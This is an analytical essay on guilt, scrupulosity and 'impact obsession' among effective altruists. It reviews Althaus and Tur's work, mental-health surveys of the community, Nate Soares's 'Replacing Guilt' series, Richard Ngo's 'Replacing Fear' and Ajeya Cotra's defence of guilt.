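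In 2023 the researcher David Althaus and the therapist Ewelina Tur, many of whose clients were effective altruists, named this pattern impact obsession. They drew on those clients, conversations with others, and their own experience of it. The impact-obsessed person wants above all to do the most good she can, and her opinion of herself depends on whether she thinks she is succeeding.

An impact-obsessed person raises her standards whenever she meets them, which Althaus and Tur call the "impact treadmill". She may spend years trying to get a job in the field she thinks most important and, once she has one, compare herself with the best tenth of the people in it. If she joins them, she compares herself with the most admired researcher. Since effective altruists tend to think that a few people do thousands of times more good than the rest, she can do well by any ordinary measure and still think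 her contribution negligible. She works when she is too exhausted to concentrate, and calls the exhaustion laziness. She may also abandon a project halfway because another might be better, or choose a dull one because she suspects that excitement has biased her towards a more interesting one.

Althaus and Tur think impact obsession can be healthy. They know of people whose self-worth depends mostly on their impact and who are happy, because they set reasonable standards and know their limits. The healthy and unhealthy forms differ mainly in motive. People with the unhealthy form are trying to escape feeling worthless or guilty, and they dwell on what they have failed to do. People with the healthy form already feel good enough and treat any further good they do as a bonus. The two forms are ends of a continuum, and a person could presumably move along it in either direction after a good or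 bad year.

They also defend the concern itself, arguing that an effective altruist's despair may be a response to facts about the world, like the grief of people after a school shooting in their town, which nobody calls a mental disorder. They complain of a double standard in which people feel sorry for a ballerina who ruins her knees by training too hard, but some treat an effective altruist's burnout as proof that the philosophy is mistaken. They think most of humanity worries far too little about distant deaths, and that someone who thinks about impact constantly is more likely to find unusual ways of helping, or to take up a cause before it is respectable. They accept that this benefit depends on the person not burning out, and that this condition is hard to meet.

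Impact obsession has much in common with clinical perfectionism, in which people base their self-worth on meeting demanding standards despite the harm this does them. But perfectionists are often rigid and waste time polishing things that do not matter, while many impact-obsessed people are flexible and good at setting priorities. Another difference is that impact obsession rests on arguments. If a therapist asks a perfectionist architect whether designing the perfect house is really more important than being a good husband, he will probably admit that it is not. An effective altruist who is asked the same question about improving the long-term future may have thought about it for years and concluded that it is more important.

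This weakens a standard treatment for perfectionism, which is to find other sources of self-worth. Althaus and Tur recommend it anyway, but they acknowledge that a hobby taken up to improve productivity is still work, as Alterman found with dancing. They answer that nobody cares only about impact. People already care about being a good friend or partner, and they can build on that without persuading themselves that it serves the cause. Althaus and Tur also advise people who have decided to rest to commit to it for a fixed period, because someone who plays a video game while thinking about the work she should be doing neither works nor recovers.

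Another exercise resembles exposure therapy. The person imagines something she dreads, such as being fired for poor work, in as much detail as she can, and keeps imagining it until the fear subsides. She then works out how she would cope. Althaus realised that even with insomnia, depression and fatigue he could live with his parents and work a few hours a week as somebody's assistant, and this made him much less afraid of becoming useless. He and Tur warn that the exercise can backfire with fears of extreme catastrophes. This limits its use for people whose work involves imagining such catastrophes, though they can still try it on the fear of losing a job.

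Some of Althaus and Tur's other advice might make the problem worse for a person with OCD. To comfort people who think they do exceptionally little good, they point out that the average American gives about $1,250 a year, and that the best global health charities are around 25 times as effective as the average charity, so giving them $50 a year does an average amount of good (1,250 ÷ 25 = 50). This may help a reader who has lost her sense of proportion, but a scrupulous reader could repeat the calculation every evening, as the woman with the coat kept going back to her friend, without becoming any calmer.

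Althaus and Tur did not test their programme as a whole. Parts of it draw on treatment manuals and published research. The research includes studies that link self-compassion to less procrastination, and studies that link motivation by fear and avoidance to lower creativity and wellbeing. For other parts, they rely on what helped them and people they know. They tell readers to try things and keep what works.

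### What the surveys measured

These accounts cannot show how common such distress is. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander had kept hearing that effective altruism attracts people with mental disorders, and in *Effective Altruists* (2015) he compared the effective altruists who took LessWrong's 2014 survey with the other respondents. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* reports a 2018 survey solely about mental health. Two more such surveys followed, one in 2021 and one designed by Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas (2023). In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss (2023) report the answers to one question about mental health in a general survey of the community.

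| Source | People | Recruitment | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Effective Altruists* | 422 effective altruists, 758 others | LessWrong's general survey | Professional diagnoses | Depression 22% against 17%; anxiety disorders and OCD about equal |
| *EA mental health survey results and analysis* | 303 | Volunteers for a mental health survey | Diagnosed and suspected disorders | 45% diagnosed; 71% diagnosed or suspecting a disorder |
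| *2021 EA mental health survey results* | 352 | People already struggling, through Slack, Facebook and a newsletter | Problems they wanted support with | Anxiety 65.8%, depression 60.2%, burnout 49.1%, OCD 9% |
| Sleegers and Moss | 3,567 in the survey as a whole | General community survey | Effect of effective altruism on own mental health | Better 36.8%, same 36.0%, worse 16.4% |
| Jennings and colleagues | About 187 | Advertised widely, but most heavily to people interested in mental health | Life satisfaction and self-rated mental health | Satisfaction 6.6 out of 10; 58% rated their mental health good or better |

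The 2018 analysis compares the figure of 45 per cent with national rates, none of which exceeds about 25 per cent. But those rates count people who have a disorder in a given year, while the survey asked whether a person had ever received a diagnosis. People with a diagnosis were probably also more likely to answer. If a quarter of all effective altruists had a diagnosis, and they were two and a half times as likely as the rest to take part, the survey would produce a figure of 45 per cent (0.625 ÷ 1.375). According to the analysis, its data cannot show whether the movement or the survey attracted people with disorders.

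The 9 per cent who wanted help with OCD in 2021 are not comparable with the 1 to 3 per cent of people who have it at some point in their lives, because the organisers were looking for people who were struggling and excluded the answers of four who were not. Their list of problems did not include guilt or scrupulosity, though at least one person wrote in guilt. In 2023 average life satisfaction was 6.6, below the European Union's 7.3 in 2018 and close to the figures for Greece and Hungary. Jennings and colleagues say their sample cannot show how common anything is in the community.

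The 2022 survey is the best of the five for this purpose because people did not take it out of an interest in mental health. More than twice as many respondents said that effective altruism had improved their mental health as said it had made it worse. *EA Survey 2022: Demographics* gives a total of 3,567 respondents, though some may not have answered this question. One person, who often heard about mental health troubles through their role in the community, had expected more negative answers, but someone who hears mostly complaints sees an unusual sample too.

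People who left because the movement made them ill seldom fill in its surveys. Suppose that for every 100 people who answered, another 40 had left, and that half of those were worse off for having joined. The share harmed would rise from 16 to 26 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers. Respondents also had to guess how they would have felt if they had never come across effective altruism, which few can do with much confidence.

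Sleegers and Moss found that highly engaged people were more likely than others to report an improvement, and also more likely to report harm. A later analysis by Moss for the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team found no significant difference by level of engagement. Both findings can be true if deeper involvement helps some people and hurts others about equally, leaving the average unchanged. The average would then offer little reassurance to someone like Alterman, who was about as engaged as anyone could be.

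### Does the movement cause the distress or attract it?

Alexander concluded from the LessWrong data that effective altruists are not unusually scrupulous. But he compared them only with other LessWrong readers, and he allowed that self-hatred and scrupulosity might draw people to the rationalist community, in which case both traits would be more common in both groups than in the general population. The survey asked about diagnoses of OCD, not about scrupulosity, which many people have without ever seeing a doctor. The difference in depression between the groups was only just statistically significant. Even if the groups were the same, four independent comparisons would produce at least one significant difference about 19 per cent of the time.

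The 2018 analysis tested whether people who were more involved had worse mental health, as one would expect if the movement were making them ill. None of its twenty comparisons was statistically significant, though 17 leaned towards better mental health among the more involved. This is some evidence against a strong harmful effect. But people who become ill often withdraw, as Alterman did, and then either count as less involved or do not answer.

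The analysis also suggests that anxious people may always find something to be anxious about. It quotes someone close to the community: "If it's not utilitarian guilt, it's feminist guilt". If that is right, leaving effective altruism would only change what anxious people feel guilty about, and a therapist who specialises in effective altruist ideas might not help, or might even make them worse.

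Selection explains some cases better than others. Elmore first learned to relieve guilt by following a rule when she stopped eating meat as a small child, and Wise also had her convictions before there was a movement to join. But Alterman remembers being the happiest person he knew before he took up the cause. He may remember those years as happier than they were, and a disposition can go unnoticed until something brings it out, but selection alone can't easily explain his account.

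Elmore believes that effective altruism attracts scrupulous people and puts them in a close-knit community where they constantly hear about what more they could do. The movement made her feel responsible for things she would never have thought of alone, including the entire future. She also credits it with helping her, because people who set priorities accept from the start that not everything will get done. The community health team, which Wise had joined, makes a similar point in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*. For example, someone who worries about climate change may fret less about her own emissions after deciding which problems matter most. The team's members work for the movement's central organisation, so they have an interest in finding that it is good for mental health, though they say that some people have had a very bad time.

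They also say that, as far as they know, nobody has compared effective altruists with people of the same age, sex, country and education who never joined. This comparison matters because many effective altruists are young and have spent years at university. *Behind the graduate mental health crisis in science* cites a 2018 finding that graduate students were significantly more likely than the general population to report anxiety and depression. A movement with many such members could have worse average mental health than the public without having harmed any of them. To find out whether effective altruism makes people scrupulous or attracts people who already are, researchers would have to measure people's scrupulosity when they first came across it and follow them for several years, including those who left.

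## Nate Soares's "Replacing Guilt", step by step

Tyler Alterman recovered after deciding that he had been using obligation to force himself to do things he already wanted to do. Nate Soares had been giving effective altruists similar advice since 2015, when he became head of MIRI and began publishing the 40 short essays of *Replacing Guilt* on his blog, Minding Our Way. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book arguing that if anyone builds superhuman AI with today's methods, it will kill everyone.

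Soares wrote for two kinds of reader. One watches television all evening, feels awful, and works frantically the next day to make up for it. The other feels guilty whenever she stops working before she is exhausted. He knew many such people, especially among effective altruists. He did not condemn their motives, and he accepted that guilt may be a good way to jolt people out of complacency. But he thought that in the long run it made many of his friends less productive and less able to do what they had decided to do.

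### Daniel and the oiled birds

The series builds on *On caring*, an essay Soares wrote in 2014. In it, he notes that he would feel much the same whether he heard that the star Sirius was as big as a million Earths or a billion. His feelings about people have the same fault, because his "care-o-meter", as he calls it, can cope with about 150 people but not billions. He compares caring to courage, in that a brave person does the right thing while afraid, and a caring person can act on the size of a problem without feelings to match.

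He illustrates this with Daniel, a student who imagines walking along a beach after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Volunteers are washing oil off birds, and one tells Daniel that he could save the bird at his feet with three minutes' work. Daniel decides that he would do it, or would pay $3 for someone else to. Since the spill covered many thousands of birds, he multiplies and finds that he cares about them enough to justify at least two months of hard work or $50,000, which at $3 a bird would save nearly 17,000. Then he thinks about hunger, war and the future of humanity, and realises that he cannot spare even the three minutes, because there is too much else to do.

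The multiplication assumes that the last bird matters as much to Daniel as the first. If he mainly wants the species to survive, each further bird is worth less to him, and the total could be far below $50,000. Soares could reply that the last bird suffers as much as the first.

The effect on Daniel is more worrying. By the end everything is his problem and he cannot do enough, which is roughly where Alterman was before his collapse. One commenter cautioned readers about an essay that tells them to distrust their feelings for the people around them, since those people can tell them when they are getting carried away. Soares writes that he would rather people joined the effort to save the world proudly than out of guilt, but *On caring* does not explain how they could. He tried to do that in the later series.

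### Aiming for good enough

Two essays come before the main parts. "Half-assing it with everything you've got" is about students writing a paper. Some do as little as possible because they resent the task. Others try to make the paper as good as they can, and feel guilty even after getting an A. Soares thinks both groups have let their teachers set their goals. He tells students to work out why they are taking the course and how good the paper must be for that purpose, and then to reach that standard with as little effort as possible.

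A policy analyst, for example, might need three hours to write a note containing what a minister needs to know. Another ten hours would make the note more elegant without changing what the minister does, so Soares would have the analyst stop after three hours.

Soares anticipates the objection that some things are too important for this method. He answers that the standard can be very high, and that when people can't reach it, they should get as close as they can. Reducing the risk of extinction is a goal of that kind, so a researcher can use the method to decide when to stop polishing a note, but not when to stop working on the problem. Soares also recognizes that perfectionists might start feeling guilty about every wasted minute, and asks scrupulous readers not to.

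The other preliminary essay, "Failing with abandon", is about people who miss a target and then give up on it altogether. Akash, a LessWrong user who studied psychology and wrote notes on the whole series, gives the example of someone who misses her target of being asleep by midnight but can still go to bed at 12.15.

### Something to fight for

In part one Soares addresses what he calls listless guilt, the vague feeling of wasting one's life that some people get after a day of video games. He does not think willpower can remove it. He recommends looking for something worth doing, and either finding it or discovering that nothing was missing. Someone who finds it may feel guilty about not doing that particular thing, but Soares regards this as progress because his later techniques work on specific guilt.

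Some people never look for something outside themselves to care about, because they believe that everyone ultimately cares only about their own feelings. Soares answers them with an allegory about a robot that collects stamps. The robot predicts which of its actions would lead to more stamps in the world and picks those, though some philosophers in the story insist that it must really be trying to raise the stamp count in its own memory. Soares argues that people can also aim at things outside their own heads.

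Soares adds a thought experiment, which *Thoughts on The Replacing Guilt Series* quotes in full. A sinister psychologist offers you a dollar for permission to shoot your dog. He will erase your memory of the deal and alter your perceptions so that the dog still seems to be there. People who refuse evidently care about the dog and not just about their experience of it.

The LessWrong user who quoted the passage thought refusing was irrational if nothing of importance would change. Another reader replied that the dog's mind would be gone, and that a person can care about this even if she can never detect the difference. The reply seems right. The example also persuaded the reviewer in *Book review replacing guilt on having something to fight for*, who had assumed until reading Soares that two worlds must be equally good for a person who cannot tell them apart. But the example shows only that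 people can care about something beyond their own experience, not that they care about strangers, or how much.

Soares suggests that people who want to care about strangers but find them irritating try seeing them as they would see a puppy. People sympathize with a frightened puppy that snaps, but they usually snap back at a frightened person. He also tells readers that they don't need to know exactly what they value before they start. Akash took this to mean that some things are so obviously terrible that people can work on them without a complete theory of what is good.

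### Dropping "should"

Part two is about the word "should". Someone who wakes up ill and thinks "I should go to the pharmacy" has given herself a choice between an unpleasant errand and being a bad person. Soares suggests that she instead think, "if I went to the pharmacy, I'd feel better at work today". She can then compare the errand with a day of feeling ill, and choose either without failing at anything. He recommends counting each "should" with a tally counter, to help notice them, and then restating each one as a consequence.

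He then tells readers to stop doing anything merely because they should. When a friend had trouble making herself clean her room, he asked whether she had considered not forcing herself. Either she would find that she did not mind the mess, or it would start to bother her and she would find a time to clean because she wanted to. Similarly, a person who wants an ice cream but thinks she should give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation may find, after dropping the "should", that she still wants to protect people from malaria. She can then balance the two wishes without treating either as an obligation.

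However, relief is an unreliable guide. Someone who has slept badly for a month may feel relieved at the thought of dropping almost anything, including work she would miss after a holiday. She would do better to apply the test more than once, when she is rested.

Soares admits that some people will do less good without the pressure. He expects others to make up for it, because resentment had been holding them back. If a quarter of a group of guilt-driven donors stopped giving, the rest would have to give a third more to keep the total the same. That could happen, but Soares offers no figures for either group.

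Soares's example of acting without guilt is Irena Sendler, who helped smuggle Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto. The Nazis captured and tortured her and sentenced her to death, but she escaped and resumed the work. Soares imagines that she saw going back as an honour rather than an obligation, though he says he has no idea what she actually felt. Sendler said in old age that her conscience still troubled her because she had done so little. She may also have felt honoured, but she is a poor example of someone who acted without guilt.

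### Half monkey, half god

The title of part three refers to people who blame themselves for not being gods when they are, in Soares's words, "ambitious monkeys". *Not yet gods* (Soares, 2015) describes people who imagine what they could have done with complete control over their minds, then feel guilty for not having done it.

In "Rest in motion", Soares says he used to treat his work as a list to finish before he could relax, so every new email set him back. But clothes always get dirty again, and there will always be another bug in the code. He now thinks of work as several streams that never end, and of rest as one of them. A family that is short of money can fret over every item in the shop, or set a monthly food budget and stop worrying about each purchase. He recommends setting a budget for effort too, as Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman did for their spending.

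Soares also says that a healthy person works toward what she wants as fast as she can sustain, and no faster. A scrupulous reader could easily turn this into a new obligation and ask herself every night whether she could have sustained a little more. Soares gives her a way out that Singer's principle does not, because he counts her comfort as part of what she is working for. She may take a holiday because she likes the sea, even if it does nothing for her output.

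### An evening lost to television

Soares deals with a particular guilty feeling using three tools, which he calls refinement, internalization and realism. Suppose a researcher means to work after dinner but watches television from eight until midnight. The next day she feels wretched, promises herself to do better and stays late at the office. The day after that, she is tired out and watches until midnight again.

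She starts with refinement, which means asking exactly what she wishes she had done. "Working" is too vague. Matuschak, a software designer who made notes on the series, adds that the alternative must also be believable. Sometimes there is no better alternative, and the guilt goes away. In her case there is one, because she could have written the four-page methods section of a paper about a new safety test. She now feels guilty about not writing that section, rather than about wasting her life.

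In the internalization step, she examines the thought that she should have written them. She asks what would happen if she never did. Her first answer is that she would be a bad researcher, which Soares would reject as just another obligation. So she asks whether she would still want the paper finished if her colleagues were certain to admire her anyway. She would, because she wants AI companies to use the test before they release their next models. She also feels guilty for not answering emails at night, as her manager does. When she imagines never answering them at night again, she feels only relief, so she drops that obligation. Her remaining guilt is about the paper, which she wants finished for her own reasons.

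At the realism step, she asks whether she could have done what the guilt requires. She had already worked for nine hours, and nobody could write well for four more every night. An hour of writing on two evenings a week is realistic, and on the other evenings she can watch television without doing anything wrong. But she still ends up watching television on the two writing evenings, so her guilt is now about that habit rather than one bad night.

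Soares wants people to direct their guilt at habits, because they can study a habit. *Don't steer with guilt* describes guilt as a tool that "works by not occurring". A speeding fine is working if drivers slow down to avoid it, but a driver who pays it every week is only losing money. Someone who regularly feels guilty about television is like that driver, and Soares advises her to look for what causes the habit and experiment with changing it.

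Akash explains that the important decision usually comes earlier than people think. The researcher blames herself for not turning off the television at ten, when she is tired and in the middle of a story, but she could more easily have eaten dinner in another room at eight. She tries that for five writing evenings and still watches television on four of them. Then she wonders whether she is avoiding the methods section because she does not understand the statistics, and asks a colleague to explain them. Over the next five writing evenings she watches television once. If she still had a four in five chance of watching each evening, she would do this well less than 1 per cent of the time, so the statistics were probably the trouble, which she would not have learned by resolving to do better.

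Soares says he wants to remove guilt-based motivation entirely, but he actually recommends much shorter guilt. He recalls realising that he had made a mistake and feeling as if someone had punched him in the gut. He thinks this feeling, which is also guilt, is useful because it makes people change what they do. In his view, the days of regret that follow add nothing if people have already learned the lesson.

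Soares offers two exercises for people who cannot let go of their regret over a mistake. They can imagine having just arrived in their own body, with its habits and history but no responsibility for its past, and ask what to change. Or they can imagine that their own child had made the same mistake, and notice how they would feel towards the child.

### The dark world

Without guilt, a person needs some other reason to act. In part four Soares turns to what he calls the dark world, in which people die for no good reason and nobody is guaranteed to come to the rescue. He thinks people often protect themselves from such facts with comforting explanations, a habit he calls tolerification and Matuschak defines as reflexively telling oneself lies about something unacceptable. For example, a person who reads about a famine may tell herself that the country's government must be dealing with it.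 Soares would have her ask what she would do if it were not.

Soares treats fear of failure similarly. In *Come to your terms*, he advises readers to "think the unthinkable" and work out exactly what is at stake. As Akash understands the essay, an outcome that someone refuses to think about can feel infinitely bad, and imagining it vividly makes it feel finite, so she can weigh it against other things. This resembles David Althaus's exercise of imagining that he had lost his job, and it could backfire in the same way for readers whose worst case is human extinction.

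In other essays in this part, Soares tries to limit how much the dark world hurts his readers. He advises people facing a choice between a bad option and a worse one to look for a third and, if there is none, to take the bad one without tormenting themselves. He also advises readers not to let their mood depend on the state of the world. A researcher may need to be grim before a difficult meeting with a company's lawyers, but being grim at dinner with her family doesn't reduce the danger from AI.

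In *Transmute guilt into resolve*, Soares makes an exception to his usual advice to stop whatever is hurting. According to Akash, the exception is the pain of seeing someone suffer, such as a beggar in the street. Many effective altruists walk past and tell themselves that their money does more good abroad. Soares does not dispute this, but he wants them to feel the pain and use it as a reason to fight, even though they may still walk past.

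### Desperation, recklessness and defiance

Part five, "Fire within", contains some of the most practical advice in the series. Soares advises people to describe what they are doing now instead of saying they are trying to do something enormous. Matuschak applies this to a biologist who is trying to cure ageing but is currently testing how an antigen reacts with a model organism, a task she can finish by Thursday. He also borrows Soares's comparison with footballers, who run for miles during a match more easily than they would if running were the point. Another essay tells readers to do the obvious things before making a decision, such as asking for help or spending five minutes listing their options.

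The part then builds up to three attitudes that Soares calls dubious virtues. Desperation, in Akash's summary, means having something one would fight for with everything one has. Recklessness means committing fully to the best available plan, even if it will probably fail, until a better one appears. Defiance is a reflexive refusal to accept a broken world. A defiant person may take time to choose how to act, but does not reconsider the refusal itself.

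Defiance can partly replace guilt as a motive because it is directed at the world and does not depend on having done anything wrong. Suppose a foundation rejects a researcher's application for money to test AI models. She might feel guilty and reread the application for mistakes, but if she is defiant, she remembers that the models still need testing and looks for another funder. However, someone worn out by years of bad news may no longer react defiantly, and Soares cannot make defiance an obligation without contradicting part two.

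The advice to be reckless is riskier. It suits a mathematician who spends a year on an unpromising proof, because she loses only the year if she fails. But a founder who commits fully to building advanced AI puts other people at risk, and recklessness makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

### Does the duty survive?

The advice about "should" is easiest to accept as advice about how to make decisions. Suppose a researcher has promised to check a colleague's test. Instead of repeating to herself that she should do it, she pictures the colleague relying on a faulty result if she doesn't. She will probably check the test, and she still has a duty to do so. Singer could accept this much, because a passer-by who thinks only about consequences will still notice the child in the pond.

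Soares writes that what a person should do is a fact about her brain and her situation, not something written on a stone tablet among the stars. Someone with enough computing power and a detailed knowledge of her brain could work it out for her. On this view, people have a duty to strangers only if their own values, fully worked out, include helping them. Soares accepts this, saying that some people do not care about anything larger than themselves and that this is perfectly fine. Singer would say that a man who feels only relief at the thought of never helping anyone still does wrong when he lets the child drown.

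Soares is not entirely consistent about this, since he also says that Sendler had done more than her moral duty, which implies that she had one. Promises are also difficult for him, because the colleague can still hold the researcher to her promise even if she would be relieved to forget it. Ajeya Cotra, in *The missing mood about EA guilt*, objects that such advice avoids the question of whether the underlying morality is true. That is a fair criticism of the techniques, which work the same way whether or not the duty is real. But Soares answers that question elsewhere in part two. Anyone who believes in duties that do not depend on what she wants has reason to reject his answer, but she can still use the tally counter.

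### Measured by what happens

Soares ends the series by saying that nature will not judge people by their actions, and that they will be "measured only by what actually happens". This sounds much like Harry telling Hermione that trying her best is no excuse. Akash summarizes an earlier essay, "Have no excuses", as advising people not to offer even legitimate excuses, and to say instead that they were not good enough, have learned something and will do better, if that is true.

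Soares means the standard to guide what a person does next, not to judge her. He denies that there are bad people and says that someone who has learned from the past has no reason to punish herself over it. His closing claim therefore shares heroic responsibility's approach to planning but not its verdict about fault. In it, he warns people not to settle for looking diligent, as Yudkowsky did in his 2008 essay on trying.

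What actually happened is a poor standard for judging how well anyone has done. Suppose a campaigner has one plan with a 30 per cent chance of getting a safety law passed and another with a 20 per cent chance. She picks the better plan and it fails. Soares tells readers elsewhere in the series to accept losing a bet that was worth making, so she has no reason to reproach herself. But judged by the outcome, she has achieved no more than someone who stayed at home.

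A scrupulous reader may also miss the distinction between judging how the future turns out and judging her as a person. She may keep telling herself "I was not good enough", which is closer to shame than to guilt, long after she has learned the lesson. She would probably do better to stop after part three.

### Readers who find little care

Dropping obligations works best for people who find, as Alterman did, that they still want to help. Partway through the series, Soares reported that three people had told him in the past few months that he had broken their motivation. One cared less about their work, another could no longer force themselves to do it, and the third could no longer use guilt to keep going. He replied that he had partly intended this, because guilt can do harm in the long run. He added that he had not yet described a replacement for guilt, so in the meantime the three had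 lost a motive that worked to some extent.

Soares suggests that people who feel little for strangers may be confusing feeling with caring, as Daniel did before he multiplied. Soares also has stronger feelings for his friends than for strangers, but he has a quiet preference for fairness too. When the two conflict, he sides with fairness, because he thinks his feelings are partly left over from life in small tribes. He admits that someone else could give up fairness instead.

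In *On 'On Caring'*, one reader found Soares's essay moving but did not share many of the intuitions behind it. The reader decided not to write a rebuttal because deeply held values seem so hard to change. If that is right, searching for something to fight for will reveal what a person already cares about and seldom give her anything new to care about.

Soares's exercises push people to find the deepest reason for what they do. Someone whose job is to reduce existential risk could be frightened to find that she cares little about it, since her friendships and income may depend on her caring. But she may have other good reasons to stay, such as interest in the problems or loyalty to her colleagues, and she can still do the work well. An engineer who tests AI models carefully because she likes careful testing still catches the faults.

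### Richard Ngo on fear

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published a LessWrong sequence called "Replacing Fear", whose title echoes Soares's. Ngo thinks fear motivates much of what ambitious people do. They learn ways of protecting themselves from danger and rejection, often as children, and keep using them long after the danger has gone. One part of a person then bullies another into working. Ngo wants people to find out what each part fears, gradually build trust between the parts, and act more from excitement.

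Ngo's approach could help the researcher with the television if Soares's tools failed. She wants her paper finished, so internalization has nothing to correct. But she may also be afraid that reviewers will read her methods section and expose her as incompetent. Soares would have her treat the evenings as an experiment, which might or might not uncover the fear, while Ngo would have her look for it directly.

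Soares and Ngo also differ about what should replace fear or guilt. Soares distrusts talk of exciting opportunities and prefers resolve. Ngo prefers excitement, which is probably more pleasant to live with. He describes internal coercion as an adaptation to scarcity and trust as an adaptation to abundance, which suggests that his method will be hardest for people who believe they have only a few years to prevent a disaster. But the method need not remove their fear of the disaster, which may be justified and can remain after they stop fearing what their colleagues think of them.

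### Evidence from readers

There appears to be no controlled trial of Soares's method. The evidence that it works is his own experience and the testimony of readers, and some of the warmest praise comes from people who did not have a problem with guilt. Akash, whose opinion is informed by his training in psychology, thinks at least a fifth of the people he knows should read the whole series. But he says he doesn't struggle much with guilt himself, so he cannot report that the tools cured him. Readers who gave up after two essays are also less likely to write about them.

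Researchers have tested some parts of Soares's programme separately. In an experiment by Juliana Breines and Serena Chen, published in 2012, students did badly on a difficult vocabulary test, and the experimenters encouraged some of them to be kind to themselves about it. Those students then studied longer for a second test than students who received a boost to their self-esteem or no message. This supports Soares's advice about self-compassion, at least over a single session. The experiment did not test defiance or dropping obligations, the more unusual parts of his programme.

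A commenter on Akash's notes had a different difficulty. Much of this kind of advice had always seemed obvious to them, but they had never managed to act on any of it.

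## Ajeya Cotra's defence of guilt and the experiments that test it

Nate Soares advises people to drop their obligations and act on what they care about. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra objects that some people do the work because they feel obligated to. Cotra spends well over forty hours a week on her job, mainly out of a sense of moral duty, and feels guilty when she falls short. That guilt has caused some of the most painful experiences of her life, but she would not choose to become someone who never felt it.

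Cotra agrees with her opponents that people who constantly dwell on their own faults can be self-absorbed and achieve little by it. She also accepts that self-sacrifice often does less good than creativity or courage, which too much guilt can stifle, and that some effective altruists would achieve more if they felt less guilty.

The tone of the advice bothers Cotra, which explains her title, *The missing mood about EA guilt*. In *On missing moods and tradeoffs*, a mood is missing when someone discusses a painful choice without seeming pained by it, which suggests that they may have overlooked part of what is at stake. One example is a person who defends limits on immigration but shows no anguish about the people those limits keep poor. Cotra hears relaxed advice about motivation from people who also believe that lives depend on the work, and wonders whether she has joined the wrong group.

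### What advice against guilt has to prove

Her central argument has three steps:

1. Some actions are wrong, and people who do them ought to feel guilty and stop, whatever they would prefer.
2. Many effective altruists believe that it is wrong in this way to do much less good than they could.
3. So anyone who wants to talk them out of their guilt honestly has to show that this belief is false.

Nearly everyone accepts the first step of Cotra's defence. People who warn effective altruists against guilt would presumably still want a man to feel guilty about hitting his children or stealing from the customers of his cryptocurrency exchange. They would not ask him to consider whether honesty matched his true values. Cotra adds the case of a kleptomaniac who may have to guard against her impulses all her life. Most people would want her to do so even if it made her miserable.

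The economist Bryan Caplan gives the kind of answer Cotra is asking for. He contrasts a "Catholic" morality, which sets extremely high standards and enforces them loosely, with a "Protestant" one, which sets moderate standards and enforces them strictly, and he thinks the second is correct. On his view, people must not commit adultery, but they have no duty to love strangers, so they have nothing to feel guilty about when they don't. Cotra has never heard an effective altruist say this so plainly, and suspects that other effective altruists would react badly to it.

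Cotra's third step is open to question, because people can have good reason to put a fitting feeling aside. Suppose a surgeon carelessly cuts an artery. Her guilt is fitting, but a colleague may still tell her to forget about it until she has stopped the bleeding, and he does not have to prove that she did nothing wrong. Someone who tells Cotra that guilt is getting in her way could be giving the same kind of advice. He would need evidence for that claim, and Cotra says that people who tell her this rarely know her well enough to judge.

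If people ought to do as much good as they can, practically everyone falls short every day, which raises the question of how much guilt the duty calls for. Cotra says that she works less than she could, spends more on herself than she needs to and has a small wedding business as a hobby, yet puts little energy into feeling guilty. Someone who felt guilty about every idle hour would therefore not be following her example. Cotra could be living by a lower standard than the one she defends, or she could hold the high standard and enforce it loosely, as Caplan's Catholic does.

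### The deserter and the priest

People often try to comfort a guilty effective altruist by pointing out that she does not expect her neighbours to live as she does, so it is inconsistent to expect it of herself. Cotra replies that people can take on duties that others do not have. Nobody has to join the army or foster a troubled child, but a soldier who enlists and then runs away is a deserter, and the fact that most people never enlisted does not excuse him.

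Cotra is right that a chosen duty can bind. But a soldier usually knows how long he must serve, and he can take leave and go home when his term ends. A student who decides at nineteen to do as much good as possible has usually not agreed to set hours or an end date, and nobody has the authority to discharge her. If she cuts back to thirty hours a week at thirty-five, it is hard to say whether she has broken her commitment or taken a break that it allows.

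Cotra also says that effective altruism felt to many people like a commandment from God rather than a free choice. This is hard to reconcile with the example of the soldier. A person who has a duty because she chose it can presumably give it up after warning anyone who relies on her. She cannot give up a commandment, but it would presumably apply to her neighbours as well, which would mean that they are all doing wrong.

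Cotra also compares the guilty effective altruist to a Catholic priest who feels guilty about lusting after a stranger. An atheist friend would sound ridiculous if he told the priest to drop the notion of "should" and listen both to the part of him that wants sex and to the part that wants to abstain. Cotra thinks the friend could reasonably either help the priest keep his vows or tell him that Catholicism is false and that he should leave the priesthood. Similarly, the effective altruist's friends should either help her meet her standard or tell her that it is mistaken.

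A fellow Catholic could also point out that Catholic teaching distinguishes temptation from sin, so a priest who feels an unwanted desire and does not indulge it has done nothing wrong. Similarly, an effective altruist who fully agrees with Singer could tell a friend that going to bed at eleven was no failure, because the friend would have done bad work at midnight. This challenges the guilt without disputing the morality behind it. But it helps only people who have misapplied their own standard, not someone who watched a film when they could easily have done another good hour's work.

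Cotra finally appeals to people whose guilt she admires, including Oskar Schindler and John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery. She doubts that either would have done more if he had felt less guilt. She may be right, but few people remember those whose guilt only made them ill, so her examples may not be typical.

Cotra accepts that the strict effective altruist view of morality may be deeply mistaken, and she has become more open to this over the past decade. She expects any wiser view to include guilt, as all moral traditions do. That is plausible, but a view with more limited duties would give people far fewer occasions to feel guilty.

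### Sorrow in place of guilt

One reader of the essay had experienced extreme guilt and did not believe it had ever made them a better person. Cotra wrote that she would not want to lose her guilt. The reader felt that way about their sorrow at the awfulness of the world, but not about their guilt.

This is a good answer to the complaint about a missing mood. A person who reads about a famine and feels nothing has missed something, but she could feel sorrow for the victims without thinking she had done anything wrong. Sorrow also seems to suit people who feel guilty because the problem is so large. A post on the EA Forum, *Guilt that doesn't track performance*, describes guilt that starts as soon as a person stops working. If she deals with whatever she thinks caused it, she starts to feel guilty about something else. The post concludes that the feeling is about the gap between what one person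 can do and what needs doing. Nobody is at fault merely for being one person, so guilt is not a fitting response to that gap.

Sorrow cannot replace guilt in every case. If a lifeguard falls asleep and a child drowns, the lifeguard should feel more than the sadness of a stranger who reads about it, because he was supposed to be watching.

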